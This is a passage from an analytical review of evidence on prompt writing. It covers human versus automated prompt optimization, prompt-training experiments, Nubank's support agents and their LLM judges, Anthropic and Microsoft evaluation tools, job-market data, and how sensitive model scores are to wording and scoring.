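Seeing more examples may have helped. By the end of the session, six of the ten people who saw 50 tweets per round had improved, compared with three of the ten who saw 10. Explanations from GPT-4o seemed to hinder improvement. Only two of the eight people who used them improved, compared with seven of the 12 who didn't. People who read the explanations also gave ratings more like one another's, which suggests that the explanations were persuading them to agree with GPT-4o. This comparison is shaky because the group with explanations started 8 points higher, which left it less room to improve, and because the researchers moved two people out of it who had turned the explanations off or never used them.

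He and colleagues also tried to improve each participant's prompts with DSPy, the programming framework with built-in prompt optimizers. DSPy could use only the few tweets that the participant had marked as good examples. The table gives average accuracy in percent for the human prompts and three of the four DSPy methods.

| Stage | Examples available | Human prompt | Bootstrapping | COPRO | MIPRO |
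|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First revision | 2.5 | 53.6 | 52.6 | 56.5 | 52.7 |
| Second revision | 4.8 | 54.2 | 53.4 | 53.8 | 53.6 |
| Fourth revision | 10.0 | 55.3 | 52.6 | 55.4 | 53.6 |
| End of session | 11.1 | 54.6 | 53.5 | 52.8 | 52.8 |

No method consistently beat the human prompts, but the optimizers had far too little data for this to show that they are bad. DSPy's documentation recommended at least 300 examples for MIPRO. The result shows that the optimizers depend on having enough data, which the participants lacked.

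Using the dataset's own sentiment labels wouldn't have solved the problem, because participants barely agreed with them. Their agreement with the labels averaged 0.11, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Their agreement with each other was only 0.25. An optimizer trained on the dataset's labels would have learned to judge which tweets are negative differently from how the participant would.

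He and colleagues recommend that users label 50 to 100 items before writing prompts. They suggest that the software could then hide those labels and show only an accuracy score, so that people can still change their minds about the task. Occasionally asking users to label the items again would keep the labels up to date. The extra work makes using an LLM somewhat less appealing, since people often use one to avoid labelling.

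### Teaching people to write prompts

Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues found in 2023 that beginners tend to change prompts haphazardly. In later experiments, lessons on prompt writing were more successful when they covered what to put in a prompt.

Ma and colleagues ran a randomized experiment with 30 novices. Each participant saw examples of a program in use, such as a travel adviser or a customized game of tic-tac-toe, and wrote a prompt to recreate it. Half then spent 40 minutes practising how to state requirements. A chatbot pointed out what they had missed or got wrong. If the program was a game, the system could also build a faulty version that followed their mistaken instruction. The other half watched a 20-minute YouTube tutorial on prompting and practised with ChatGPT.

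The requirements group's average score rose from 21.9 to 40.9 out of 100, while the tutorial group's rose by 0.7 points. After training, participants could also revise their prompts after seeing ChatGPT's output. Eight of the 15 in the requirements group made meaningful changes to the requirements, compared with two of the 15 in the tutorial group. Most of the tutorial group changed only the wording or nothing.

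The overall score gives equal weight to whether the prompt states the program's requirements and whether the model's output meets them. The requirements score rose by 25.4 points and the output score by 12.7. The output gain matters more to a user, and it is still much larger than any gain from the tutorial. But the training closely matched the test and came immediately before it. The examples also showed participants exactly what the program should do, so the experiment didn't test whether people can work out what they want.

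In *Teaching Prompt-Based Programming with LLMs*, Tran, Marwan and Price (2026) tested a 45-minute lesson that could fit into an existing course. They analysed results from 55 engineering students, most in their first year. Each test problem showed pairs of inputs and outputs, such as the list 1, 2, 3 turning into "abc". Students had to spot the pattern and prompt an LLM to write code that reproduced it. One group learned to specify the input, the output, the transformation between them and any unusual cases, while the control group learned to read Python code.

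The prompting group gained 10.8 percentage points and the control group 1.1. The difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.056), and the 95% interval runs from no benefit to about one and a half extra problems out of eight. Some of the benefit may have come from familiarity with the test, since only the prompting group had practised on that kind of problem.

The lesson had a clearer effect on confidence, which rose by about 3.5 points on a scale from 0 to 10 in the prompting group and 2.2 in the control group. The control students felt much more able to write prompts even though they had learned nothing about prompting and hardly improved at it. This result and the high ratings in He and colleagues' study are good reasons to distrust surveys in which people report that a course or tool has improved their prompts.

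Professional developers also leave details out of their prompts. In *Prompt Coach*, Mehra, Singi and colleagues (2026) gave 15 software developers at the consulting firm Accenture an hour with an AI tutor that asks questions about their prompts, such as what a function should do if its input list is empty. Before the session, the developers' prompts scored 80 out of 100 for clarity, but 51 for stating constraints and 53 for error handling. Afterwards, when they wrote prompts without the tutor, clarity was unchanged, while constraints had risen to 66 and error handling to 69.

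The three studies measured different things, so only the direction of the changes is comparable. All scores are out of 100.

| Study | Participants | Training | Change with training | Change in control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | 30 novices | 40 minutes on requirements | +19.1 | +0.7 |
| Tran and colleagues | 55 engineering students | 45-minute lesson | +10.8 | +1.1 |
| Mehra and colleagues | 15 professional developers | 60 minutes with an AI tutor | +8.7 | No control group |

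The Accenture result is the weakest of the three. The study had no control group, so some of the gain may come from practice or easier tasks. A language model scored the prompts on the same eight qualities that the tutor coaches, and nobody checked whether the resulting code was better. A prompt can score higher for mentioning errors without leading to a better program.

Training can improve a writer's prompts without clearly improving their work. In *The Effect of Education in Prompt Engineering*, journalists wrote short texts with an LLM before and after a training course. They felt more expert afterwards but found the LLM less helpful. The change in experts' opinions of the texts depended on the difficulty of the task, and the effect on ordinary readers was mixed. A better prompt may add little to the final text because journalists can already write and edit well.

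### How much people differ

In pilot tests for Ma and colleagues' experiment, untrained novices averaged 28% on the tasks, while an expert got full marks. Training closed about a quarter of the gap between the average novice's starting score and a perfect score. The best score after training was 63, and the largest individual gain was 43 points.

Training also didn't make the novices' scores more alike. The standard deviation of the requirements group's scores rose from 14.6 to 18.4, and people with low starting scores gained no more than others. In Tran and colleagues' study, each additional standard deviation of programming experience was associated with 0.56 more problems solved out of eight, slightly less than the estimated benefit of the lesson. So part of what looks like prompting skill is knowledge of the subject. A student who has learned to think about empty lists and word order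 when writing code will also think of them when writing a prompt.

Vocabulary seems to matter less. Tran and colleagues cite work by Lucchetti and colleagues, who found that beginners' coding prompts fail more because of missing information than because of wrong technical terms. Similarly, in Ma and colleagues' experiment, missing requirements were associated with worse outputs, while incorrect ones made almost no difference. Participants wrote few incorrect requirements, though, so that comparison is less certain.

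### Help while writing

Some tools help people write a prompt without trying to teach them. Kühl and co-authors tested an interactive assistant of this kind, called PromptPilot, in a randomized experiment with 80 people and three work-related writing tasks. The median score was 78.3 with PromptPilot and 61.7 without it. The benefit is substantial, but these people still had the assistant, so the result doesn't show that they could write better prompts without it.

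*Promptile* (2026) describes a tool that finds useful fragments in a person's old prompts and offers them for reuse. People typed significantly less with it and rated their own performance at 5.38, compared with 4.50 for an ordinary interface, though these ratings have the same weakness as other self-reports. The tool avoids a problem with rewriters because the added text comes from the user's own old prompts and the user chooses what to include.

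Ma and colleagues made the most direct test of whether a tool can replace training. They ran every participant's prompts through Prompt Maker, a popular rewriter that adds structure, roles and other standard techniques. This raised the tutorial group's gain from 0.7 points to 7.3, about a third of the way to the 19.1 points that the requirements group gained without the rewriter.

Prompt Maker could supply requirements that are common to many programs. For instance, it often added an instruction to announce a tied game, which GPT-4o wouldn't do without one. But the customized version of Connect4, a game in which players try to line up four pieces, was supposed to cross out the winning cells. Prompt Maker didn't add that requirement to any of the 51 prompts that lacked it, since nothing in them suggested it. It also introduced mistakes. Four of the five people who had asked for a list labelled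 A, B, C got a numbered list instead. In two cases, the word "interactive" led Prompt Maker to request a full web application, which the model then built badly.

A single rewriter can't represent all such tools. A rewriter that asked questions might have uncovered the missing requirement, but switching to a stronger task model didn't. When Ma and colleagues ran the same prompts on o3-mini, a reasoning model, the requirements group's gain grew to 23 points and the tutorial group's to only 2. The newer model followed instructions better, so people who had written more instructions benefited most.

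## Evidence from working systems, tools and jobs

Companies that run AI products decide for themselves which parts of prompt writing to give to an optimizer. Nubank, a bank with over 100 million users, has published a detailed account of its choice. Its staff write and revise the prompts for its customer-support agents by hand, and use an optimizer only on the prompts for the LLM judges that grade those agents.

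### Nubank's customer-support agents

*Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes five agents, which handle card delivery, debt, credit limits, card management and questions about products. The card-delivery agent can look up the details of a customer waiting for a new card, check the delivery status and order a replacement.

The agent's prompt has several parts that staff can change separately, including general instructions, reply templates, tool descriptions, and step-by-step routines adapted from the procedures for human staff. When a judge flags a failure, such as an address the agent didn't verify, the team finds the responsible part of the prompt, edits it and reruns the evaluation. The team also keeps some decisions out of the prompt. If a task always needs the same two lookups, an engineer combines them into one tool so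 the model can't do them in the wrong order.

Staff also have to keep up with changes in the models. GPT-4.1 looked up a customer's data before answering even when no instruction required it, but GPT-5 did so only if the prompt told it to. Adding one instruction fixed this, and the GPT-5 version then failed less often than the GPT-4.1 version on every measure except conciseness.

### Optimizing the judges

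The card-delivery agent has five judges that each check one thing, such as whether replies are concise. To build them, three analysts who knew the bank's procedures each labelled every sample conversation as a pass or a fail and explained their decision in writing. The majority verdict counted as the correct answer. The five sets range from 90 to 888 samples and total 2,130, so the analysts made about 6,400 judgements.

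The team then ran GEPA on the judges' prompts, with GPT-4.1 mini as the task model and GPT-5.1 as the reflection model. GPT-5.1 received both the judges' errors and the analysts' explanations. GEPA used 70% of the samples, and the team kept the other 30% for testing.

One judge checks whether the agent collected a full address before sending a replacement card. With the starting prompt of about 12 lines, the judge penalized agents for not asking for an address even when nobody needed a new card or the customer had already confirmed the address on file. GEPA's prompt has about 80 lines and covers both cases before it gets to the address. It also specifies that an apartment number or a landmark counts as an extra detail, but the word "residential" doesn't. These are the bank's own rules, and GEPA could find them only because the analysts had applied them and explained why.

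The table gives percent accuracy on the test samples for the four judges with published results. The third column shows the score for always giving the more common answer.

| What the judge checks | Labelled samples | Most common answer | Starting prompt | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures to reissue a card | 888 | 51.1 | 77.8 | 82.0 |
| Address collection | 90 | 77.8 | 68.9 | 88.9 |
| Use of delivery data | 816 | 56.6 | 58.1 | 73.0 |
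| Conciseness | 246 | 51.1 | 74.0 | 76.9 |

Gupta and colleagues say that the address result shows the risks of manual prompt engineering, because the starting prompt did worse than always giving the same answer. But that prompt was deliberately brief and had not been repeatedly revised by an expert. The test set was also only 27 conversations (30% of 90), and GEPA's prompt got just three more right than the constant answer did. The published margin of error for its score is zero, but it only reflects repeated runs on the same conversations. The result could easily be very different on 27 new ones. The 15-point gain for the delivery-data judge was measured on about 245 test samples and is much more reliable, though that judge still disagrees with the analysts more than a quarter of the time.

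The team also checked whether different models gave the same verdicts with the same prompt. They used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which two judges agree, and pₑ is the share expected by chance. If two judges each mark half of the conversations as failures, pₑ is 0.5, and agreement on 87% of cases gives a kappa of 0.74. For the judge that looks for failures to reissue a card, kappa between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini rose from 0 with the starting prompt to 0.745 with GEPA's. Kappa between GPT-5 and another reasoning model, o3, reached 0.950.

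High agreement is useful because it lets the bank change the judge model without changing the results much. But the verdicts can still be wrong, since two models that follow the same detailed prompt can make the same mistakes. Gupta and colleagues attribute the starting kappa of 0 to GPT-4.1 mini giving every test conversation the same verdict. That would make it right about half the time, but they report 77.8% accuracy for the same model and judge. The two analyses presumably differed in some way, so the rise in agreement is hard to interpret.

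### Results with customers

Nubank used the judges' scores to rule out weak new versions of its agents before testing on real customers, starting with 1% of traffic. To measure satisfaction, it surveyed customers right after the conversation on how willing they were to recommend the service. It also measured the self-service rate, the share of requests resolved without a human agent. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

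| Agent | Satisfaction | Satisfaction compared with human experts | Self-service rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt management | +40 | −23.6 | +2.9 |
| Card management | +38.3 | −1.1 | +4.8 |
| Card delivery | +37 | −10 | +29 |
| Product explanations | +12.3 | −6.2 | −1.5 |
| Credit limits | +4.5 | −7.1 | +7.5 |

Four of the five AI agents improved on both satisfaction and self-service rate. Passing every difficult customer to a person can raise satisfaction but would lower the self-service rate, so it can't be the main explanation for these agents' gains.

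Better prompts can't explain the whole 37-point gain either. The original card-delivery agent could only search a knowledge base and transfer customers to a person. Later versions could track a delivery and send a new card, which is what many of these customers want. The gain therefore measures a complete redesign. GEPA contributed indirectly, by improving the judges that helped the team choose between versions. Gupta and colleagues don't report how the project would have gone with the original judges, so GEPA's share of the gain is unknown.

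Card-delivery versions with fewer judged failures also satisfied customers more, which is the study's best evidence that the judges were useful. The two best versions cut the failure rate by 20 to 25 points, while one that barely changed it brought almost no gain in satisfaction. But this covers only 11 versions of one agent, and some of them also had better tools. The pattern doesn't hold across agents. The debt agent's failures fell by only 3.5 points, but satisfaction rose by 40. The credit-limit agent's failures fell by 15 points on one judge and 11 on another, but satisfaction rose by only 4.5.

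The account comes from Nubank's own staff, and companies have little reason to publish failed projects, so five successes at one bank don't show how often such projects succeed. Anthropic's *Improving skill-creator* gives a smaller example with the same limits. Its tool edits the short descriptions that determine when Claude uses a skill, a reusable set of instructions. Anthropic ran the tool on its own document-creation skills and saw improvement on five of the six public ones.

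### Two current tools

Anthropic and Microsoft now offer tools that take over some of the work Nubank's staff did, including collecting examples and designing the judges. *Automating eval design and hillclimbing with Claude* (Martin, 2026) describes two commands for Claude Code. One builds an evaluation for an application, and the other makes one change to the application at a time to improve its results on that evaluation ("hillclimbing"), with some examples held back to detect overfitting.

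To build an evaluation, Claude interviews the developer and looks for inputs. It uses records of real use if there are any. Otherwise it turns to bug reports, then to five or ten cases that the developer writes by hand, and finally to cases it makes up from the application's code. It shows the developer every input and waits for confirmation before proposing the cheapest suitable grader. If the output is a label from a fixed list, ordinary code can check it. If many answers could be good, an LLM judge checks a list of specific claims about the output instead of scoring it from 1 to 5.

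Martin also gives ways to recognize a bad evaluation. Stronger models should usually score higher, and if they don't, the tasks may be ambiguous or the grader faulty. The best model should score well below 100%, or there will be no room to measure an improvement. But a task that fails on every run may be impossible. Developers shouldn't collect only cases that the current model gets wrong, because the evaluation would measure that model's quirks.

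Another of Martin's rules is that the task should state everything the grader checks. Yang and Li's financial-analysis task broke this rule because it did not state its template.

Microsoft's *Agent optimizer in Foundry Agent Service overview (preview)* (2026) describes a tool that rewrites the instructions and tool descriptions of agents that are already running. The developer chooses the agent, a set of tasks and the evaluation criteria. The tool can also compare different task models. It is in preview, and Microsoft advises against using it in production.

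Microsoft's *The agent optimization loop and how we built it in Foundry* uses the example of an agent that approves business trips to show how fixing a prompt by hand can break other cases. The agent approves a $4,800 trip without checking the budget. A developer adds a rule about expensive trips, and the agent starts sending emergency trips, which it used to handle well, to a manager. Changing the wording again fixes the emergency trips but breaks two other cases. Foundry's optimizer avoids some of these failures by scoring each new version on all the tasks. Microsoft found that a stronger reflection model improved the results more than any other single change, including a stronger task model, but gives no figures.

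| | Anthropic's commands | Microsoft's agent optimizer |
|---|---|---|
| What the user supplies | An application, real inputs or a few handwritten ones, a choice of judge model | A working agent, a set of tasks, evaluation criteria, a choice of models |
| What the software does | Finds or invents more inputs, proposes and builds a grader, tries changes one at a time | Runs the agent, diagnoses failures, writes new versions, scores and ranks them |
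| Safeguards | Held-out examples, a judge that isn't the model under test, comparisons that hide which output is new, pauses for approval | Scores on each criterion, a comparison with the current version, a developer's approval, a way to go back |

Anthropic's held-out examples address the winner's curse. The six steps in Microsoft's overview don't include a final test on separate tasks, so a developer who wants an unbiased score for the winning version needs to set some tasks aside. Microsoft gives running times for sets of 3 to 10 tasks, and with so few, the highest score could easily be due to luck. If the developer hasn't set up the scoring model properly, every score is zero and no error message appears.

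Microsoft relies more on the developer's judgement. It has seen the optimizer make changes that passed the evaluation but caused new failures on inputs outside it, which is why it says a person must approve each new version. Microsoft calls a proposed fix "a starting point for validation" and tells developers to review the changes, the results for each scenario, the cost and the delay instead of just accepting the version with the highest score.

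Both tools can also draft the material used to check the search's results. Microsoft's can generate the tasks and evaluation criteria from a one-paragraph description of the agent. The company says these are only a first approximation and that the evaluation limits what the optimizer can achieve. A developer who accepts them unread has left both the prompt and the definition of a good result to a language model.

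Approving a draft is easier than writing one, but it may not involve much thought. In *Claude's new auto eval tool*, Husain (2026) describes trying Anthropic's commands on conversations from an apartment-leasing assistant. Before he and a colleague had read any conversations, Claude asked them to choose a failure to evaluate and recommended one about transferring calls. It later showed them totals and asked whether they would have scored any case differently, which they couldn't know without seeing the cases. The grader it built combined four checks into one result.

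Husain was impressed by how many real problems Claude found, but decided not to use the tool yet. The tool's developer told Husain he would update it in response. Husain teaches a course on evaluation and helped write a competing set of tools, so he isn't a neutral reviewer. But his main objection fits what Shankar and colleagues found about criteria drift. If people work out what they want by reading outputs, a tool that collects their criteria first will get worse ones.

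### Whether prompt writing is finished as a skill

In March 2024, IEEE Spectrum's *AI Prompt Engineering Is Dead* reported that prompt engineering might be best left to the models. Its main source was Rick Battle, whose experiment with Gollapudi had produced the Star Trek prompt. Battle said that no human should optimize prompts by hand again, and that people should "just develop a scoring metric" and let the model do the optimizing.

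That conclusion was strong for an experiment in which no optimized prompt beat the best hand-written one on new questions. The article's other example, NeuroPrompts, beat human prompts on automatic measures of how attractive its pictures were, a narrow test of skill.

The article's subtitle was "Long live AI prompt engineering", and its second half argued that the work would continue. Tim Cramer, an executive at the software company Red Hat, expected companies to need prompt engineers "for quite some time", because the job involved much more than asking a model questions. Austin Henley, who had studied how companies build AI assistants, said that it was easy to build a prototype but hard to turn it into a finished product. A product has to fail gracefully, produce output in the right format and avoid rare but harmful answers.

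Willison (2024) objected to Battle's word "just". He wrote that developing a metric to determine which prompt works better is one of the hardest problems in generative AI. He thought "prompt engineer" would be a good title for someone who could solve it reliably, if people didn't already take it to mean someone who types prompts. Ma and colleagues make a similar argument about requirements.

Search Engine Journal's *Head Of Anthropic’s Claude Code Says Prompt Engineering Not That Important* reported on an interview with Boris Cherny in July 2026. Cherny, the head of Claude Code at Anthropic, said that the skill of using Claude is now less about prompt engineering and more about giving it a task that seems slightly too hard, along with a way to check its own work. He said experienced programmers tend to specify too much because older systems required it, and he advised treating Claude like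 a coworker.

Cherny's example was a request to rewrite Claude's desktop app in another programming language. He told Claude to run the old app, take screenshots, compare them with the new version pixel by pixel, and not stop until it was done. The prompt is short and uses no tricks, but it contains a goal, a metric and a rule for when to stop. Claude could also check every part of the new version against the old app. Someone who wants a better reply to an upset customer has no such reference, which is why Nubank needed thousands of human judgements.

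Cherny still advised users to see where Claude struggles and fix it, in some cases with "better prompting". In February, Willison (2026) had quoted him as saying that Anthropic was still hiring developers because someone "has to prompt the Claudes", talk to customers and decide what to build. Cherny also leads a product that sells better if people believe it is easy to use.

Cherny and Willison mostly agree about what work remains. Both treat checking the output as central, and neither defends the search for magic words. Their disagreement is partly about whether to call this work prompt engineering. The claim that prompt-writing skill is no longer needed is most plausible for finding phrases such as "take a deep breath" and least plausible for deciding what counts as a good answer.

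### What job advertisements show

Cherny also said that prompt engineer had been one of the most popular job openings about a year earlier. The best available count doesn't support that. *Prompt Engineer* (Vu and Oppenlaender, 2025) analysed 20,662 LinkedIn advertisements from April 2025 for prompt engineers and four established data and AI jobs, such as data scientist. Only 72, about one in 290, were for prompt engineers, and their share of all jobs would be much smaller.

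These 72 advertisements listed a different mix of skills from the others, with the most emphasis on knowledge of AI (22.8%) and communication (21.9%), followed by prompt design (18.7%) and creative problem-solving (15.8%). Vu and Oppenlaender conclude that prompt engineering is more a skill for many professions than a profession of its own. Their data come from a single month, so they can't show whether the job was disappearing or had never been common. The data also predate the wide use of AI agents.

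Evidence that employers want prompting as a general skill is less direct. Fortune (2025) described it as a skill all workers now need to master, and cited a survey in which 99% of human-resources leaders had been asked to add AI skills to job requirements. But it also reported that generative-AI terms appeared in only 3 of every 1,000 job advertisements on Indeed, after a 170% increase in a year. The survey answer alone is weak evidence of demand, although employers may value a skill without advertising for it.

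Later counts are higher, partly because they measure something broader. According to PwC's *2026 Global AI Jobs Barometer* (2026), 2.8% of US job advertisements in 2025 required AI skills, and the number of such advertisements rose 66% in a year to more than a million. PYMNTS's *AI Is Coming for Your Job Title* reports that 4.2% of Indeed's advertisements mentioned AI in December 2025, a record. An advertisement can require AI skills that don't involve prompts, such as training models, or mention AI without requiring any skill in it. The figures show that demand for AI-related work is growing from a small base, but they don't measure how much of that work is writing prompts.

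Job title counts are even less informative about skill. AI engineer was first on LinkedIn's 2026 list of fast-growing jobs, and many people with that title presumably write and test prompts, but the title is broad. Indeed Hiring Lab, the job site's research group, counts "Applied AI Engineer" and "AI Engineer (Autonomous Agents)" as the same job, so its totals depend on how it groups titles. At Nubank, the judges' prompts included knowledge from three operations analysts, and a search for prompt engineers would have missed them.

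## Tests of reliability: changed wording, changed models and flawed metrics

Prompt optimizers usually try to raise an average score, but someone who asks for a reliable system may want something else. "Reliable" can mean at least four things:

- a high average score
- the same answer when the same input is run again
- the same answer when someone words the request slightly differently
- good behaviour on matters that the metric leaves out

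A prompt can improve on one of these and get worse on another. Suppose the shop that sorts complaints runs each of 100 messages ten times with each of two prompts. The old prompt is always right on 80 of them and always wrong on the other 20. The new prompt is always right on 70 and right half the time on the other 30.

| | Old prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 80% | 85% |
| Messages sorted correctly in all ten runs | 80 | 70 |
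| Chance that two runs on the same message agree | 100% | 85% |

An optimizer that maximizes average accuracy would pick the new prompt. The shop might prefer the old one, because staff can learn which kinds of message it gets wrong and check those. But consistency alone isn't enough, since a prompt that labels every message a complaint is perfectly consistent. The table also can't show whether the new prompt stopped flagging messages about injuries, because nobody scored that.

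### Repeated runs

Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) found a real case of this kind in *Prompting Science Report 1*. They asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini each of 198 graduate-level science questions 100 times per prompt. The standard prompt included a line specifying the answer's format, and a second version omitted that line. The table gives the approximate percentage of questions that each model got right in all 100 runs, in at least 90 and in at least 51.

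| Model and prompt | All 100 | At least 90 | At least 51 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, with format line | 30 | 36 | 47 |
| GPT-4o, without it | 22 | 30 | 46 |
| GPT-4o mini, with format line | 30 | 33 | 39 |
| GPT-4o mini, without it | 17 | 23 | 42 |

Removing the line made no clear difference to how many questions the models usually got right. But it cut the share of questions that GPT-4o always got right by 8.6 percentage points, and the share for GPT-4o mini by 12.1. Both drops were statistically significant. A developer who looked only at the most common answer to each question would have seen no reason to keep the line. Some of the drop may come from scoring, because a question no longer counts as always right if the scorer can't read even one of its 100 answers.

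The answers varied even though the researchers set the model's temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses words, to 0. They also compared prompts that began with "Please" and "I order you". Overall, politeness made no clear difference to GPT-4o. On two questions, however, the wording changed its accuracy by more than 60 percentage points, with "Please" doing better on one and "I order you" on the other. These were the most extreme of 198 questions, but differences that large over 100 runs are very unlikely to be luck. A rule such as "be polite" can therefore affect the answers to some questions and still be useless as general advice.

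A developer who needs consistency can build it into the metric, for instance by counting an example as correct only if the model gets it right in all five of five runs. Each score then requires five times as many runs.

### Small changes of wording

Early tests found that wording had a worryingly large effect on models. Sclar and colleagues (2024) tested open models with format changes that kept the meaning the same, such as added or missing punctuation. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) cites accuracy swings of up to 76 points from that work.

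Some of this sensitivity comes from the scoring. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 versions of the instructions. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, they first scored the open models in a common way, by checking which option the model rated most probable. The accuracy of Gemma 2, a small open model, ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the version, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When they instead let the model write an answer and had an LLM judge whether it matched the right one, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points. The ranking of the four open models also became much more stable, with the average correlation between versions rising from 0.30 to 0.92.

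Rigid scoring can be fixed without an LLM judge. On maths problems, Hua and colleagues used a program that recognizes equivalent expressions, and its scores were about as stable as the judge's. Multiple-choice scores can also depend on how the options are worded. In *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026), rewording only the correct options raised scores by 5 to 9 points.

Hua and colleagues conclude that prompt sensitivity is largely an artifact of evaluation. This conclusion is fair for average scores but less so for single questions. They had people check the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. The answer was right with some templates and wrong with others for 27% of the questions, and for 48% of the very hard science questions. The averages hardly moved because gains and losses cancelled out.

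Faghih and colleagues found the same pattern when they reworded the questions themselves. They tested 13 models on factual and maths questions, and had people check about 1,250 of the rewordings. Average accuracy usually changed by no more than 5 points, yet for up to 23% of questions, the verdict on the original wording differed from the most common verdict across all the wordings. A small Qwen model had one of the highest rates of changed verdicts on factual questions, but its accuracy on them didn't change at all. The rates for factual questions overstate how often answers switched between right and wrong, because they also include switches between a wrong answer and no answer. Larger Qwen models and models that reasoned at length before answering were more stable, but their verdicts still sometimes changed.

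In *The Wording Effect*, Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) report larger effects. They gave eight open models an average of about 20 rewordings of each problem, and used a lenient LLM judge to avoid rigid scoring. Phi-4, one of the stronger models, solved 93.4% of grade-school maths problems in their original wording and 99.2% in at least one wording, but only 38.2% in every wording.

The 38.2% figure is less bad than it sounds. If a model had an independent 5% chance of failing on each wording, it would get only about 36% of problems right in all of 20 wordings (0.95²⁰), even though 95% of its answers were correct. The figure also depends on the language models that wrote and checked the rewordings, some of which may have lost information that the problem needed. When Thakur and colleagues used other models for writing, checking and judging, the average share of problems that a model solved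 in the original wording but missed in at least one other fell from 46% to between 34% and 36%. Still, a customer sends a question in only one wording, so a failure on that wording matters even if the model would have answered the other 19 correctly.

Some tasks are much less sensitive to wording. *KairosAgent* (2026) describes a forecasting agent whose accuracy changed by at most 1.95 points when its rules for using tools were reworded. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) reports no statistically reliable change from rewording 262 prompts about whether to attend first to a living being or an object.

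None of these studies tested whether optimized prompts are more or less stable than ordinary ones. An optimizer could make a prompt less sensitive by adding clear rules, or more sensitive by fitting it to the phrasing of the validation examples. Developers can check this with little effort by adding a few rewordings of each test example and counting how many verdicts change.

### Requirements that a prompt leaves out

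Faghih and colleagues tried to make models more stable by having them reword a question several times before answering it. The share of correct answers rose for six of the seven models they tested. GPT-3.5's share rose only from 9.2% to 12.3%, which would still count as an improvement under a metric based only on correct answers. But its share of wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2%, because it declined to answer far less often.

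Many prompts have a similar gap between what the developer scores and what users need. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) studied this gap using 20 plausible requirements for each of three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. A travel adviser, for example, should warn people about the weather or mention visa rules. Each prompt stated 10 of the 20 requirements for its task. They then checked the outputs against all 20, using either a short program or an LLM judge that agreed with people about 96% of the time.

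In 41.1% of cases, a model met a requirement at least 98% of the time even though the prompt didn't state it. Models did best on format requirements, such as opening with a summary (70.7%), and worst on requirements that apply only in some situations, such as mentioning visas for trips abroad (22.9%). On average, compliance was 22.6 percentage points lower when a requirement was left out of the prompt.

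Models' good guesses about unstated requirements were also fragile. Yang, Shi and colleagues compared successive versions of GPT-4o and Llama 3 and found that unstated requirements were almost twice as likely as stated ones to lose more than 20 points in an update. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely than the May version to write text that readers could skim. A developer who had not written that requirement down would probably not have tested for it either.

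Stating every requirement doesn't solve the problem. Models met 98.7% of requirements when a prompt stated only one, but with 19 in the same prompt, GPT-4o met 85.0% and a Llama model 79.7%. Some requirements conflicted with each other, and the models overlooked others because there were so many. Models meet many requirements without being told, so leaving those out can make a prompt work better.

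Ordinary optimization helped only a little with these long prompts. The table gives average compliance with all the requirements on the three tasks, using the Llama model.

| Method | What guides it | Compliance (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompts | – | 79.7 |
| OpenAI's prompt rewriter | No scores | 80.6 |
| COPRO | An LLM judge's overall score | 81.9 |
| COPRO with separate checks | A check for each requirement | 85.5 |
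| Search over which requirements to state | A check for each requirement | 83.5 |

The same optimizer, COPRO, gained more than twice as much when its metric covered each requirement separately. Part of that advantage may come from tuning on the same checks that the researchers used in the final test, although the test examples were new. The last method in the table also made the prompts more than 40% shorter, but in every case someone had to think of the requirements first.

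### Tuning prompts before comparing models

Most benchmarks give every model the same prompt. Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues (2025), in *Optimization before Evaluation*, argue that this can mislead a company choosing a model, because the company will tune the prompt to whichever model it picks. The researchers, most of whom work for the software company SAP, compared five unnamed models released in 2024 on three public benchmarks and five of SAP's own datasets. They scored the models with a shared prompt, then used TextGrad to tune the prompt for each model and scored them again. On the public benchmarks, they also tried MIPRO, which tunes instructions and demonstrations together.

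To compare the rankings before and after tuning, they used Kendall's tau:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in reversed order) / all pairs

A tau of 1 means that the ranking stayed the same, and −1 means that it was reversed. (A correction for ties changes the formula slightly.) The average tau was 0.23 with TextGrad, which corresponds to about six of the ten pairs among five models keeping their order and four reversing. With MIPRO it was 0.36. The table gives the top model on six of the datasets before and after tuning with TextGrad, with its score in percent.

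| Dataset | Test examples | Best with shared prompt | Best with tuned prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (maths) | 300 | B (85.0) | D (93.0) |
| OpenbookQA (science) | 500 | C (97.4) | B (97.2) |
| Writing database queries | 56 | C (66.2) | E (72.6) |
| Sorting users' requests | 158 | B and C (88.6) | B (89.2) |
| Answers from help documents | 61 | A and D (77.0) | A (82.4) |
| Product advice | 74 | C (68.2) | E (71.3) |

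On product advice, model C went from first place to last. But many of the changes in rank may be due to chance. On GSM8K, the five models started within 4.3 points of each other, and each score has a standard error of about 2 points. After tuning, their scores on OpenbookQA were even closer, between 94.8% and 97.2%. Several of SAP's test sets are tiny, and the one for database queries includes examples from the training set. The researchers ran each optimizer only once. They say that optimization raised the top score on every dataset, but the top score on OpenbookQA fell slightly.

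A few changes are too large to dismiss. Model D gained nearly 12 points on GSM8K, and one of its answers shows how this can happen. Asked how many trees a man has left, it correctly calculated 91, but its last sentence said that he has 91 trees left after 10 years. The scoring program takes the last number in a response as the answer, so it recorded 10. The tuned prompt told the model to put its final answer prominently at the end, and the same calculation then counted as correct. When extracting data from delivery notes, model B improved from 24.6% to 73.1%, at least partly because it stopped returning empty fields.

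Tuning can therefore remove an unfair handicap, though better scoring would have fixed the tree problem without tuning. But tuning with MIPRO also lowered model A's score on OpenbookQA from 97.4% to 85.4%, so a comparison based on that run would have underrated the model.

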